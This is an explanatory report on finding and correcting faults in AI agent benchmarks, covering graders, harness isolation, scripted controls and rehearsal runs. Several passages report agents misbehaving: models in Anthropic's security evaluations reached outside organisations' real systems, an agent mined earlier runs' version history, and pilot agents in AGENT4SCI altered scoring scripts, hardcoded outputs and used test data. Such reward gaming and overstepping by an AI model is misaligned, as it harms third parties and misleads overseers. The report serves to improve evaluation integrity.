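Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each task and the evaluators repeat every failed run. Half of the runs succeed the first time, and half of the rest succeed the second time, so the score rises from 50% to 75% without any change in ability. Evaluators can avoid this by repeating every run the fault affected, whether it passed or failed.

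When the repair changes the tasks, a rerun amounts to a new version of the benchmark. The release post for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. One task required a query in PostgreSQL, but its tests were written for another database system's dialect. Evaluators could perhaps have re-graded stored answers to that task. Eight other tasks gave agents too few computing resources for at least one valid approach, and an agent that ran out halfway left no finished answer to grade. Most of the agents in the comparison scored higher on the new version, by up to 12.1%. Because the gains were uneven, adding a constant to the old scores would not convert them into new ones.

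### Publishing a warning

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three on its own archive and had added notes to the leaderboard. Liu gives the team full credit for this fast and open response. According to the notes, costs are overstated by different amounts in different rows, the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds, and users of the transcripts should remove the grader's actions before analysing what the agent did.

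The published numbers stayed the same, and by 3 November the team had not recomputed the costs or changed the archive. A warning like this can stop a reader from drawing a false conclusion, but it does not provide the correct result. For example, if one agent scores "at least 0.20" and another scores 0.29, the reader still cannot tell which is better.

The warning may also not reach people who need it. Someone who downloaded the transcripts in August, or copied a score into a paper, has no reason to visit the leaderboard again. Liu proposes including a machine-readable list of errors in the dataset, with the affected records and the rule for correcting them, so that anyone who downloads the data also gets the warning.

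### When the scores guide the repair

Correcting results requires choices, and after the counted round the evaluators know the scores, which can influence those choices. Suppose two agents each solve 60 of 100 tasks, but a grading fault marks 6 of each agent's solved tasks as failed, so both score 54. The evaluators expected more from the first agent, so they read only its failures and correct the 6 errors they find. The first agent now leads 60 to 54, although every correction was right.

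Reading both agents' failures restores the tie but does not find any false passes. If the grader also passed 4 of each agent's 40 unsolved runs, both agents would start at 58, and correcting every false failure would raise them to 64. That is further from the true score of 60, because the false passes had partly offset the false failures.

| Runs that the evaluators inspect | Scores if there are no false passes | Scores if each agent has 4 false passes |
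|---|---|---|
| None | 54 and 54 | 58 and 58 |
| The first agent's fails | 60 and 54 | 64 and 58 |
| Both agents' fails | 60 and 60 | 64 and 64 |
| All runs of both agents | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |

This can happen without dishonesty. People usually look for an explanation only when a score is disappointing. Model developers also have a reason to report a task that wrongly fails their agent, but little reason to report one that wrongly passes it. Many of the 28 repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 began as user reports, and the model developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of the repairs. The release post describes outdated dependencies, insufficient resources and instructions that did not match the tests. These problems mostly make agents fail undeservedly.

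*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists two grading faults, each with a measured effect on one model. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks from the evaluator METR. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's result by 17%. A corrected score for either model is comparable only with scores that have had the same fix, because the fault may also have marked older agents' solved runs as failures.

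OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also started from failures. It examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all of which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests imported a function by a name that the task never mentioned, "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name failed.

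The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which the auditors selected from those that were hard to pass. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 unaudited problems may also contain faults, especially tests that let wrong patches through.

Re-grading with better tests could have corrected many of the wrong verdicts. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory, which means the models had seen them during training. Re-grading cannot show how a model would have done without that exposure. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which is newer and harder.

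The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and retracts the company's recommendation. The audit looked for tests that were too weak as well as tests that were too strict, and human reviewers considered weak tests the most common issue in 9.4% of the tasks. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the leading model must have passed some broken ones, so passes need checking as much as failures do.

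### Consequences outside the results

Some faults do damage that correcting the results cannot repair. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of 141,006 stored runs for cases where a model had reached the internet from a test environment. The company found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained access to outside organisations' real systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the test environments had noticed. Anthropic stopped its security evaluations and began informing the organisations, but it could not undo the access.

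The stored transcripts made this review possible, but a late search can still miss incidents. The first scan overlooked a group of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. It also revised its explanation of the first three incidents. It had accepted the models' stated belief that the real systems were part of a simulation as the explanation, but after further experiments it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real.

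Anthropic writes that carefully validating every path to the internet before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner, as would live monitoring. A rehearsal would only have needed to check whether the test machines could connect to the outside world. It would not have had to reproduce the incidents, which involved only seven runs in total.

### When later correction is sound

Correcting a problem late is much better than leaving it unreported, which seems to be common. Liu cites a study of 50 public code repositories, none of which reported how many runs had failed or been skipped. A correction can still be credible when evaluators already know the scores. They can limit the influence of that knowledge by applying the same rule to every agent, and to passes as well as fails.

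*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* corrected the results of the 4,320 runs that it could not regenerate. It replayed each run's recorded actions against a clean copy of the database and compared the final state with the reference. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The four agents' scores fell by between 24.0 and 33.6 points, so the fault had inflated some scores more than others. Inspecting only the failures would have covered the 126 runs that had failed the database check and missed more than 1,300 false passes.

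The corrected result also leaves the two best agents too close to rank. They finished 1.2 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 6.0. The replay could correct verdicts but not add the runs or tasks needed to find a clear winner.

A correction like this depends on good records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends storing the agent's submission along with the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. Evaluators also have to know which runs used the faulty configuration. A commentary in SC Media, a computer security trade publication, warns that by the time someone asks, the logs may have expired, and the software version and configuration changes may never have been recorded. It recommends keeping a dated record of every run that includes the harness version, network settings and model configuration.

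Readers need to see what the correction changed. τ²-bench published a table of scores before and after its banking repair, and since release 2.0.0 it has kept results from the old and new versions on separate leaderboard tabs.

Evaluators have to arrange most of this before the counted round, and they can test it in a pilot by replaying a few stored runs and comparing the new verdicts with the originals. When Liu did this with HAL's graded runs, the replay reproduced the recorded verdict for 97% of the Tool-Calling runs but only 84% of the Generalist's. If a pilot revealed a mismatch that large, evaluators would still have time to find out what the records lacked and start storing it.

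## Which checks can be made with scripted agents?

Evaluators can use scripted agents to start testing a harness before they run a real one. A scripted agent is a short program that submits a prepared answer, or carries out a fixed list of actions, without calling a model. Its author knows what verdict it should get, so any other verdict means something is wrong with the task, the harness or the grader. These checks are the cheapest part of a pilot. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested the graders of several benchmarks on prepared submissions without calling a model, and each stage took less than a second. Tasks that need a container take longer, but they still incur no model fees.

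| Check | What the script does | Required result | What a surprise points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Submits the known correct answer | Pass | A broken environment, an overly strict grader or a wrong reference |
| Do-nothing agent | Ends at once and submits nothing | Fail on every task that requires work | A grader that rewards an unchanged environment |
| Plausible wrong answers | Submits work that is almost right, or only looks right | Fail | Missing or weak tests |
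| Repeated grading | Has the same finished run graded twice | The same verdict | Randomness in the tests, or a grader that alters what it grades |
| Planted fault | Runs a harness that the evaluators have deliberately broken | An alarm from the matching check | A check that does not work |
| Isolation | Looks for traces of an earlier run and for the answers | It finds neither | Incomplete clean-up, or files and connections left open |

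A script can hand its answer directly to the grader, which is fast, or act inside the environment, which also tests whether the harness can launch it, collect its work and store the record. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work in the construction industry, replays the correct actions through the same harness that the models use. This can reveal faults outside the grader. On the HAL leaderboard, for example, the harness stored a zero when the Generalist left a conversation without the stop marker. A script that changed the booking correctly and then left in the same way would also have scored zero, which would have exposed the fault before anyone paid for a model run.

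### The reference solution must pass

If a task's reference solution fails grading, the agent is not the cause. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) studied whether a small coding agent solves more tasks when its scaffold reminds it of its last finding. When Renor graded the reference fixes for 129 public coding tasks, only 37 passed, so an agent that wrote the correct fix for every bug would have scored 29%. Because the study used a small model, a low score might not have looked odd.

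The failures were mostly caused by the installed software. Adding packages that the tests needed raised the number of passing tasks from 37 to 68. Another 44 tasks, all on FastAPI (a library for building web services), failed because the environment had too new a version of one of FastAPI's dependencies. Renor then installed the newest version that each project's own settings allowed, and 105 tasks passed. Renor excluded the other 24 under written rules. Most were FastAPI tasks, so the usable set has a slightly different mix of tasks from the original.

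When a real agent fails, the evaluators may well suspect the agent first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, reports 28 faults in its graders, 24 of which caused correct work to fail. The researchers had at first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

If the grader only compares submissions with the reference answer, the reference will pass even when it is wrong. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) had a wrong reference answer in a task about a dragon dance. The reference gave a speed of about 1.41 metres per second, which would have moved one of the dragon's handles at 2.26 metres per second, above the limit of 2. The calculation had considered only whole seconds and missed a peak at 14.48 seconds. To catch errors like this, evaluators need a second way to get the answer. *From Dead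 Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* added one, a script that solves every case by the method the task description prescribes and records the size of the remaining error.

The reference is also only one form of the correct answer, and the grader should accept others. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested the answer keys of a biology benchmark with correct answers in several phrasings and with answers that should fail. This exposed two bugs. In one, the key expected the word "sample" followed directly by a number, but the harness's clean-up step had put an underscore between them. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long sequences of calls to online services, a grader rejected the simplest correct solution because the service reported success with code 201 and the grader accepted only 200.

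A control with a known correct answer can also reveal that scores of zero come from a bug in the evaluator. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) compares methods for finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong. In one test, the team planted errors in stored runs and had each method pick out the altered step. The evaluator built its list of candidate steps from the altered run, where the altered step no longer qualified as a candidate, so every method scored zero. One method was a control designed to recognise exactly this kind of error, so its zero exposed the bug. Without the control, the team could have concluded that the task was too hard or the planted errors unsuitable. After the team fixed the bug, the control found the altered step every time.

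A score of zero from real agents can be ambiguous even when a reference solution passes. Every model failed in two of the settings in *APIFlow-Bench*, although a reference solution satisfied the grader. The paper does not establish whether the models failed because the settings are hard or because of how they were built.

### The do-nothing agent must fail

τ-bench did badly on this check. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns immediately, without a word or an action, passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

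The passes come from customers who ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader requires only that the database be unchanged. A working agent is not guaranteed this 38%, because it fails the task if it wrongly changes the ticket. It can therefore score lower than an agent that does nothing.

These tasks are worth keeping, since a real airline agent has to refuse some requests. The grader needs to check more, for example whether the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not be changed. Evaluators who cannot change the grader can publish the do-nothing score beside the others, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. Of the agent benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA had reported a comparable baseline, which was a search engine.

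A grader that fails every submission would also fail the do-nothing agent, so each task needs a reference solution as a second control. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* graded 580 coding tasks twice before any agent worked on them, once with the reference patch and once with no patch. All 580 reference patches passed. One task also passed with no patch and was removed.

The study repeated these gradings when the harness changed. With the final version of the software that isolates each run, all 481 reference patches passed and no empty patch did. The verdicts, exit codes and test summaries matched those from the previous version. Without these controls, a difference between the agents' scores before and after the change could have come from the new software or from chance.

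### Plausible wrong answers must fail

A grader can pass both controls and still have weak tests, because an empty submission is easy to reject. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which generates computer tasks for training agents, therefore adds near-misses. Let e be the score that the grader gives, s₀ the state before any work, s⁺ the solved state and s₁⁻, s₂⁻ and so on a set of nearly solved states. The grader must satisfy

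e(s₀) = 0, e(s⁺) = 1, and e(sₖ⁻) < 1 for every k

The last condition allows partial credit but not full marks. If a grader fails any of the three conditions, the system generates a new grader and tests it on new solved and nearly solved states. It discards the task after two failed repairs.

Evaluators can make near-miss submissions by damaging the reference solution. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Veritas*, where they needed trustworthy official verdicts to compare automatically written graders against. For SWE-bench Verified, they deleted one of the lines that the reference patch adds. For Terminal-Bench, they stopped the reference script early or corrupted one of its output files. For τ²-bench, they removed the last action that changed the database. A damaged solution can still be correct, for instance if the deleted line was only a comment, so the team reviewed by hand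 every submission whose verdict differed from the intended one.

Other wrong answers imitate the signs of success that the grader checks for. Some τ-bench tasks require particular text in the agent's reply. Zhu and colleagues wrote an agent that outputs all the data, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than the agent that did nothing. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes a fluid simulation task in which the grader gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task description and reported zero for a quantity that should have revealed errors. A grader can prevent this by recomputing such quantities from the submitted output.

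Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of repairing false passes in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log but did not check that the database had executed it. This overstated success by 32.5 percentage points. In mock runs, agents also succeeded at another type of attack every time, which was suspicious. They could directly reach a server that should have been accessible only through the attacked application, and closing this route lowered success rates by 10%. In all, the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points. The two effects presumably overlap, because an agent passes by completing any one of several attacks. The benchmark was still in development, so no published scores had to be corrected.

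### The same submission must get the same verdict twice

Evaluators can repeat the grading, restoring a clean environment each time. A changed verdict then suggests randomness, such as a test that depends on how fast the machine is. *CFAgentBench* replayed its reference solutions five times, and all of them passed every time. Five repeats are weak evidence about a single task, since a test that wrongly fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row. The results across all the tasks are much better evidence that such tests are not widespread.

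If the evaluators grade a run twice without restoring anything in between, a changed verdict or environment shows that the grader altered what it was grading. τ-bench's grader has this fault. It carries out the reference solution in the agent's own environment and returns the right verdict, but leaves the reference solution's data in place. This inflated the τ-bench scores in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*.

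τ-bench's own software uses that verdict and never looks at the database again, so the leftover data do no harm there. The study's harness graded each run separately after the conversation had ended. By then the database already contained the reference solution, and the grader compared the reference with itself. An agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check.

Two scripts would have caught the problem. One grades a finished run twice and compares the verdicts, and the other checks that the database is the same after grading as before. Neither needs a model or a person. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* recommends running both automatically whenever the harness's code changes. Its suite also grades runs in different orders, in case grading one run affects the next, and makes the grader crash halfway to check whether it restores the database and reports the error.

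### A planted fault must set off its check

When a check finds no fault, either the harness is sound or the check does not work. Evaluators can find out which by deliberately adding one fault at a time to the harness and seeing whether the right check detects it. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* planted faults in the graders for τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and for a small artificial benchmark. For example, one faulty grader passed everything and another ignored the database. The study's suite of checks caught 54 of the 57 planted faults that demonstrably changed a grader's behaviour. The three misses were the same fault, once in each setting. It hid the grader's internal errors, so the check on error handling found nothing to examine and recorded "not applicable". Evaluators should investigate such an entry before they treat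 it as harmless. The study's author also designed all the faults, so the result does not estimate how many unknown faults the suite would find.

The same idea can be used to test a collection of prepared answers. Zhang and colleagues deleted one check from the grader at a time and looked for an answer whose verdict changed. If no verdict changes, no answer in the collection tests the deleted check, and correct verdicts on the collection are no evidence about that part of the grader.

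Planted faults also kept Zhao and colleagues from accepting reassuring results too early. They used six controls to check whether their altered runs could be recognised from the editing alone. All the results were within the limits the team had set, but when they deliberately planted editing artefacts, they could show that only three of the controls would react. They therefore recorded the matter as undetermined.

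A planted test can give away the answer. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, mixed true statements with subtly false ones to see whether its scorer could separate them. In the first version, the item names showed which statements were false, and true and false statements alternated, so a scorer could have got everything right without reading the code. The study replaced that version with one that used neutral names and put the statements in random order.

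The requests that reach the model need similar checks, especially when evaluators rehearse on their own machines for an official evaluation elsewhere. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* prepared agents for a competition with its own scoring system. In the first local set-up, the model's name contained "gemma4", which made the agent software label the results of tool calls differently from the official scorer, so the model received different text. This difference could not be detected from the scores, which were 3 and 5 of 24 tasks solved in two local rounds and 4 and 4 on the competition's hosting service.

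The study developed eight checks that compare local requests with the official configuration, including role labels, tool descriptions, length limits and the point at which the scaffold summarises earlier messages. It tested them by making 85 harmful and 18 harmless changes in four scripted scenarios, with a mock server in place of the model. The right check caught the harmful change in 317 of the 325 runs where one applied. In the eight misses, the change left the prompt's length the same and the check could compare only the number of tokens. In the 24 runs where it could compare the tokens themselves, it caught every such change. None of the 72 runs with harmless changes failed a check, although 24 produced warnings.

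A mismatch detected by a check may still have little effect on the score. The study later measured four differences in prompts over 4,620 runs of a small model and detected no change in the share of tasks solved. The largest estimated effect was a drop of 2.1 points (95% interval −4.4 to +0.4). Correcting the requests removed one possible explanation for a difference in scores but did not noticeably improve this agent.

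### Earlier runs and answers must be out of reach

To check for leftover state, a script can create a file or change a database entry in one run and look for the change in the next. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), which builds tasks from everyday applications, rebuilds each environment twice from a clean state and compares the files, calendars, reminders, notes and emails. This tests whether the set-up is repeatable, but not whether the clean-up works after an agent has changed the environment. Evaluators should therefore also have a script make such changes, then compare the environment before the run with the environment after the clean-up.

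Runs can also affect each other when they happen at the same time. Renor's early checks showed that file paths in the memory feature pointed to folders on the host machine, so agents working on different tasks at the same time would have shared their notes. A test with one run at a time would miss this, so at least two scripted agents have to run together if the counted round will run agents in parallel.

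To check whether an agent could find the answers, the script needs exactly the permissions that the real agent will have. It can look for reference solutions and hidden tests, try to alter the grader's files, and try to connect to the internet, which was left open in Anthropic's security evaluations.

A Berkeley audit shows that benchmark scores can depend heavily on isolation. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the researchers' program scored 100%, or close to it, on six well-known agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. It scored about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, the other two benchmarks. The audit measured how exposed the benchmarks were. It did not estimate how often agents on their leaderboards had exploited the weaknesses, so it does not show that the published scores were wrong by anything close to these amounts.

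A scripted isolation test checks only the escape routes that its author thought of. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* describes seven versions of the software that isolates agents from the host machine, each of which passed all of its own scripted escape tests. The first version passed 52 of 52 but had four serious weaknesses. Its builders found one, and separate AI agents assigned to attack the design found the other three. The attackers found five more in the next two versions. Most of the nine involved things that the host shared with the container, such as disk space and files that the host handled after the agent had written them. The seventh version had 200 tests, and the attackers found no weaknesses of high or medium severity in it. Evaluators can similarly have someone other than the harness's builder write the isolation tests.

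### Faults that scripts cannot reach

Some harnesses do not allow all of these checks. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* tried its suite on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but had no reliable reference to submit because AppWorld constructs the correct final state only inside its own run loop, and an outside script could not reproduce it. Language-model graders need a model call for every verdict, so grading prepared answers is no longer free, and one correct verdict does not guarantee the same verdict next time.

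Scripts also do not call a model, so they never hit request limits, receive truncated replies or use up the token allowance. A script that finishes in three seconds is little evidence that a real agent will have enough time, and replaying a fixed list of commands does not test whether the scaffold can interpret what a model writes.

A scripted agent also cannot try an approach that its author did not foresee. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, contributors and reviewers read the records of 168 runs by real agents and found nine correct results that the graders had wrongly failed, even though the graders had already been reviewed. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) has several leading agents attempt each new healthcare task, and people then read the transcripts with help from language models. They look for unintended shortcuts, such as a grading script left in the agent's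 container, and for instructions that reasonable agents interpret in different ways. A task with either problem goes back for redesign.

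## What can only a rehearsal with real agents reveal?

Unlike scripts, real agents decide when to stop, and this can go wrong. In Renor's study, the coding agent used a tool to submit its patch. In 2 of 16 runs with the reminder, the agent kept resubmitting the same patch after the tool had confirmed the submission, 441 times in one run and 385 in the other. The scaffold ended a run only when the model replied with text and no tool call, so both runs continued to the limit of 500 turns.

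The verdicts stayed the same, but the loops distorted another measurement. Renor also counted how often agents repeated an earlier action after the scaffold had shortened the conversation to save space. On those 16 tasks, the reminder seemed to add 8.5 repeats per shortening, but without the needless resubmissions the difference was 0.2.

Limits that look generous can cut work short. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which the winning system had its own limit of 30 minutes for repairing each security hole. Compiling Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code, took most of that time, so the system failed to repair a hole that one of its components could repair in the laboratory. Conversations can also grow longer than the model can process, which happened in 26 of 100 runs in a later batch of Renor's.

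Agents may also read an instruction differently from the person who wrote the grader. According to Anthropic, some of METR's tasks told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction failed while those that ignored it did better. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. A reference solution would reveal neither problem if its writer made the same assumptions as the person who wrote the grader.

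### The rehearsal for the materials study

Kim's study of materials discovery shows how a rehearsal can change an evaluation. In the counted round, sixteen agents ran simulations on a shared computing cluster. Eight had to pass checks on their work, and the other eight received the same scientific advice without enforcement. The 65.5-hour rehearsal used one agent of each kind. The pre-registration excluded these two agents from the results, so Kim could fix any problems they exposed without altering a result.

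In more than a dozen cases, a success signal referred to the wrong thing. The set-up program, for example, reported success with the wrong database. The simulation software could return a normal exit code after a fatal error in its input, even though it had produced no valid calculation. The watchdog, a program meant to detect when an agent had stopped working, had never been used on a live process, and nobody had run the module that submitted jobs to the cluster.

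Kim responded with a general rule that a step's success must be judged by what it has produced. The other fixes dealt with time, activity and money.

| What the rehearsal showed | What Kim changed |
|---|---|
| A simulation could exit normally after a fatal error | A job counted as successful only if the expected output existed |
| One agent lost 39.2 hours to a dialog about an account limit that nobody answered | Agents ran without an interactive screen, and a check before launch confirmed that the account had enough credit |
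| Status files and modification times could suggest activity in a blocked or dead session | The harness looked at whether the transcript was growing |
| The cluster's scheduler reported less than half of the computing time used | The harness calculated usage from the records of completed jobs |
| Rereading text held in the provider's cache made up 59% of the cost | Each agent had a spending limit of $280 as well as a token limit |

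The metering fault could have undermined the study without producing an odd result. Each agent was allowed 1,610 processor-hours, but the meter showed less than half of actual use, so an agent could have used more than 3,200 before the meter reached that limit.

The spending limit ended 12 of the 16 runs in the counted round, and the other four ended when the agents filed their reports. Active sessions lasted 33 to 79 of the 168 hours allowed, so money limited the agents far more than time did. Evaluators can predict which limit will take effect first by dividing each limit by the rate of use observed in a pilot. For instance, an agent that spends $5 an hour will reach a $280 limit after 56 hours.

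Kim also checked the numbers with a job that used exactly the software the agents would receive to simulate a crystal whose storage capacity Kim had already calculated. The launch rule allowed the two results to differ by up to three standard deviations, and they differed by 0.41.

### The launch gate and the faults that remained

Kim then started one agent alone. The other fifteen could begin only after the first met nine conditions, including a growing transcript, sound billing, database files that matched their list, jobs that reached the cluster and returned, usage meters above zero, an active watchdog and a working channel for reporting problems.

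This agent was one of the counted sixteen, so no extra run was needed. This is easy to defend because such conditions depend on the apparatus, not on how good the agent's research is. A small drawback was that Kim made three revisions to the rules before the other agents launched, and the first agent received them as notices during its run.

Several faults still affected the campaign. All the agents used the same account on the cluster, and only a rule in their instructions kept them out of each other's files. Through a shared directory, one agent's draft report reached a second agent, and the first agent's progress file overwrote a third's. Both recipients noticed and set the material aside. Every agent also received a notice about an infrastructure problem that was false. Kim retracted it a day later, but four agents had already abandoned work that was running properly. In another agent's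 workspace, a clean-up process killed other processes four times, including simulations that then had to start again.

The controller, the program that set up workspaces and enforced budgets, also had faults. Eleven agents lost time because of them, usually 14 to 16 hours, which Kim added to their deadlines. No agent reached its deadline, so the extensions mattered little.

Kim repeated the main comparisons without the agents involved in the file mix-up, and again without the four that had acted on the false notice. The results kept their direction and significance. This is reassuring about the study's large effects, but with at most eight agents in each group, these comparisons could easily have missed a small effect.

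The rehearsal differed from the campaign in ways that may explain some of these faults. It ran two agents instead of sixteen, which put much less load on the shared system, and they worked with about a seventh of the database. They also ran in interactive sessions, while the campaign used sessions without a screen. That switch was a sensible response to the unanswered dialog, but the long rehearsal had not tested the new mode, and the launch gate only partly made up for this.

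Two agents were also too few to show how the answers would be distributed. Fifteen of the sixteen agents named the same crystal as the best, and Kim's hidden answer key had excluded it because the database entry lacked some of the material's charged components. Because almost every agent was wrong, the study had essentially no power to detect whether enforced checks made the conclusions more valid.

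The agents sent 58 requests for help during the campaign, 54 of them about infrastructure. A rehearsal would therefore benefit from a channel for such requests and a rule about which questions the evaluators may answer. Kim's controller supplied operational information but no scientific guidance.

### Run every configuration and count the runs

A rehearsal should include every combination of model, scaffold and experimental condition that will appear in the counted round, because a fault may affect only one of them and the condition under study may not take effect. In the first version of Renor's experiment, the scaffold asked the agent to write notes it could consult later. None of the six trial runs produced a note. The full experiment would have compared agents without memory to agents with an empty memory, and the result would have looked plausible. Before seeing any result on the 48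 tasks of the first comparison, Renor switched to inserting the agent's last finding automatically.

The same model can also behave differently on another computing service. Without the reminder, fragments of the model's private reasoning leaked into the output in 5 of 32 runs on one service and in none of 16 on another. Renor considers different serving software the most likely cause. Evaluators should therefore rehearse on the service they plan to use, with as many parallel runs as they plan to use there. The rehearsal should include the longest and most demanding tasks, since these will reach the limits first.

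The evaluators then compare how many runs started, finished, reached the grader and left a stored result. Suppose 60 runs start, 57 finish and 50 reach the grader, but the results file contains 60 scores. The file looks complete because the harness has entered a zero for each of the ten ungraded runs. If 20 runs passed, the reported score is 33%, while the pass rate among graded runs is 40%. Neither figure is reliable until the evaluators know why the other ten weren't graded.

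The four numbers should come from separate records, such as the log of the program that launches the runs, the transcripts, the grader's output and the results file. Comparing only the first number with the last would have missed the problem on HAL, where all of the Generalist's runs had scores but only 51% had reached the grader. Kim's metering fault also showed up only when a second record didn't match the scheduler's.

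### Read the transcripts and look for outliers

According to Anthropic, an agent's failure should seem fair, meaning that a reader of the transcript can see what the agent got wrong. After Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a researcher found several faults in the benchmark. The grading rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and nobody could reproduce some tasks exactly because their results depended on chance. The model scored 95% after repairs, but the new runs also used a less restrictive scaffold, so not all of the increase came from better grading.

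Passes need the same attention. After the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues had two coding agents repair security holes from the final under laboratory conditions. Automatic tests checked whether each repaired program could be built, resisted the original attack and still functioned correctly. Two people reviewed the patches that passed and found faults in 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without fixing its cause. The review took two person-weeks, while the model fees came to about $340.

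An agent can also pass with a correct answer it didn't earn. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by looking through the version history left by earlier runs. The transcript would show this, but the final answer might not.

Evaluators who cannot read everything can start with a random sample and add any results that look strange. According to Anthropic, when a current leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent. This is less likely to hold for benchmarks designed to be beyond current models. Comparing tasks with one another can also help identify broken ones.

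| Pattern | What to suspect | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| All agents fail a task that should be easy | An impossible task, perhaps because of a missing file or an unstated requirement | The last steps of the transcripts and the grader's output |
| An agent passes hard tasks but fails easier ones of the same kind | A shortcut, such as a leaked answer or a weak test | The step at which the agent obtained its answer |
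| Weaker agents pass a task that stronger ones fail | An instruction that conflicts with the grader | The instruction and the grading rule, side by side |
| Many runs stop after the same time or number of steps | A limit that is too low, or a tool that hangs | The last tool call and its reply |

METR's tasks with a target score fit the third row. The other patterns can also have innocent explanations. A task that takes a person five minutes may be hard for a model, and an agent can have uneven skills. An outlier is a reason to read the transcript, but not enough reason to remove the task.

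### Shortcuts in the AGENT4SCI pilot

Agents asked to improve a score may find shortcuts that nobody thought to test for. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents could improve published machine-learning models in fields such as chemistry and astronomy. In a 12-task pilot, the researchers gave an agent the original paper, code and data, and asked it to improve the reported metric.

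Five of the 12 tasks produced severe "evaluation gaming", which took four forms:

- reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data
- using the test data to choose a model or its settings
- changing the scoring script or inventing a new metric
- writing the final outputs directly into the code, or copying them from earlier runs

Zhong and colleagues do not assume that the agent meant to cheat. Scientific code often comes without a clear metric, a fixed split between training and test data, or complete scripts. The agent then has to make choices that the evaluators should have made, and it has a reason to pick whatever raises the score.

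The final version, AGENT4SCI, has 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks. For each task, the team first reproduced the published result, fixed the data split and had two people check the environment independently. The team also split each run into three stages. The agent under test works without access to the test data and submits a model. A second agent runs that model on the test data with the standard scoring script, and a third reads the transcript for signs of misconduct. The agent under test can therefore no longer select favourable test cases or alter the official score.

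The auditing agent flagged none of the counted runs. Zhong and colleagues checked this result by having three different agents re-audit half of each tested agent's runs, and these agents also flagged nothing. Together with the hidden test data, the audits are good evidence that the protocol closed the shortcuts seen in the pilot. They are weaker evidence that no other shortcuts remained, and the team says it cannot rule out subtler ones, such as a self-serving interpretation of the task.

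Under a debatable rule in the protocol, the team repeated the whole run if an agent finished without saving a model that could be evaluated. Repeating the run makes sense when the harness is at fault, but the agent's instructions included saving the model, so the rule also gives a second chance to an agent that forgets. Renor instead counted every run in the main comparison, including those with loops and overflows. A pilot shows which unusual endings occur, so evaluators can decide how to treat them before they know which agents' scores the decision will affect.

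### Check a model-based grader against people

The auditors in AGENT4SCI were language models, so a clean verdict from them meant little until someone had tested them. Zhong and colleagues did this with transcripts from the pilot, and auditors from three model families flagged every known case of cheating. People also read a sample of the clean runs from the main evaluation and agreed with the auditors' verdicts. The known cases only test whether auditors recognise familiar kinds of cheating, so they may still miss new kinds.

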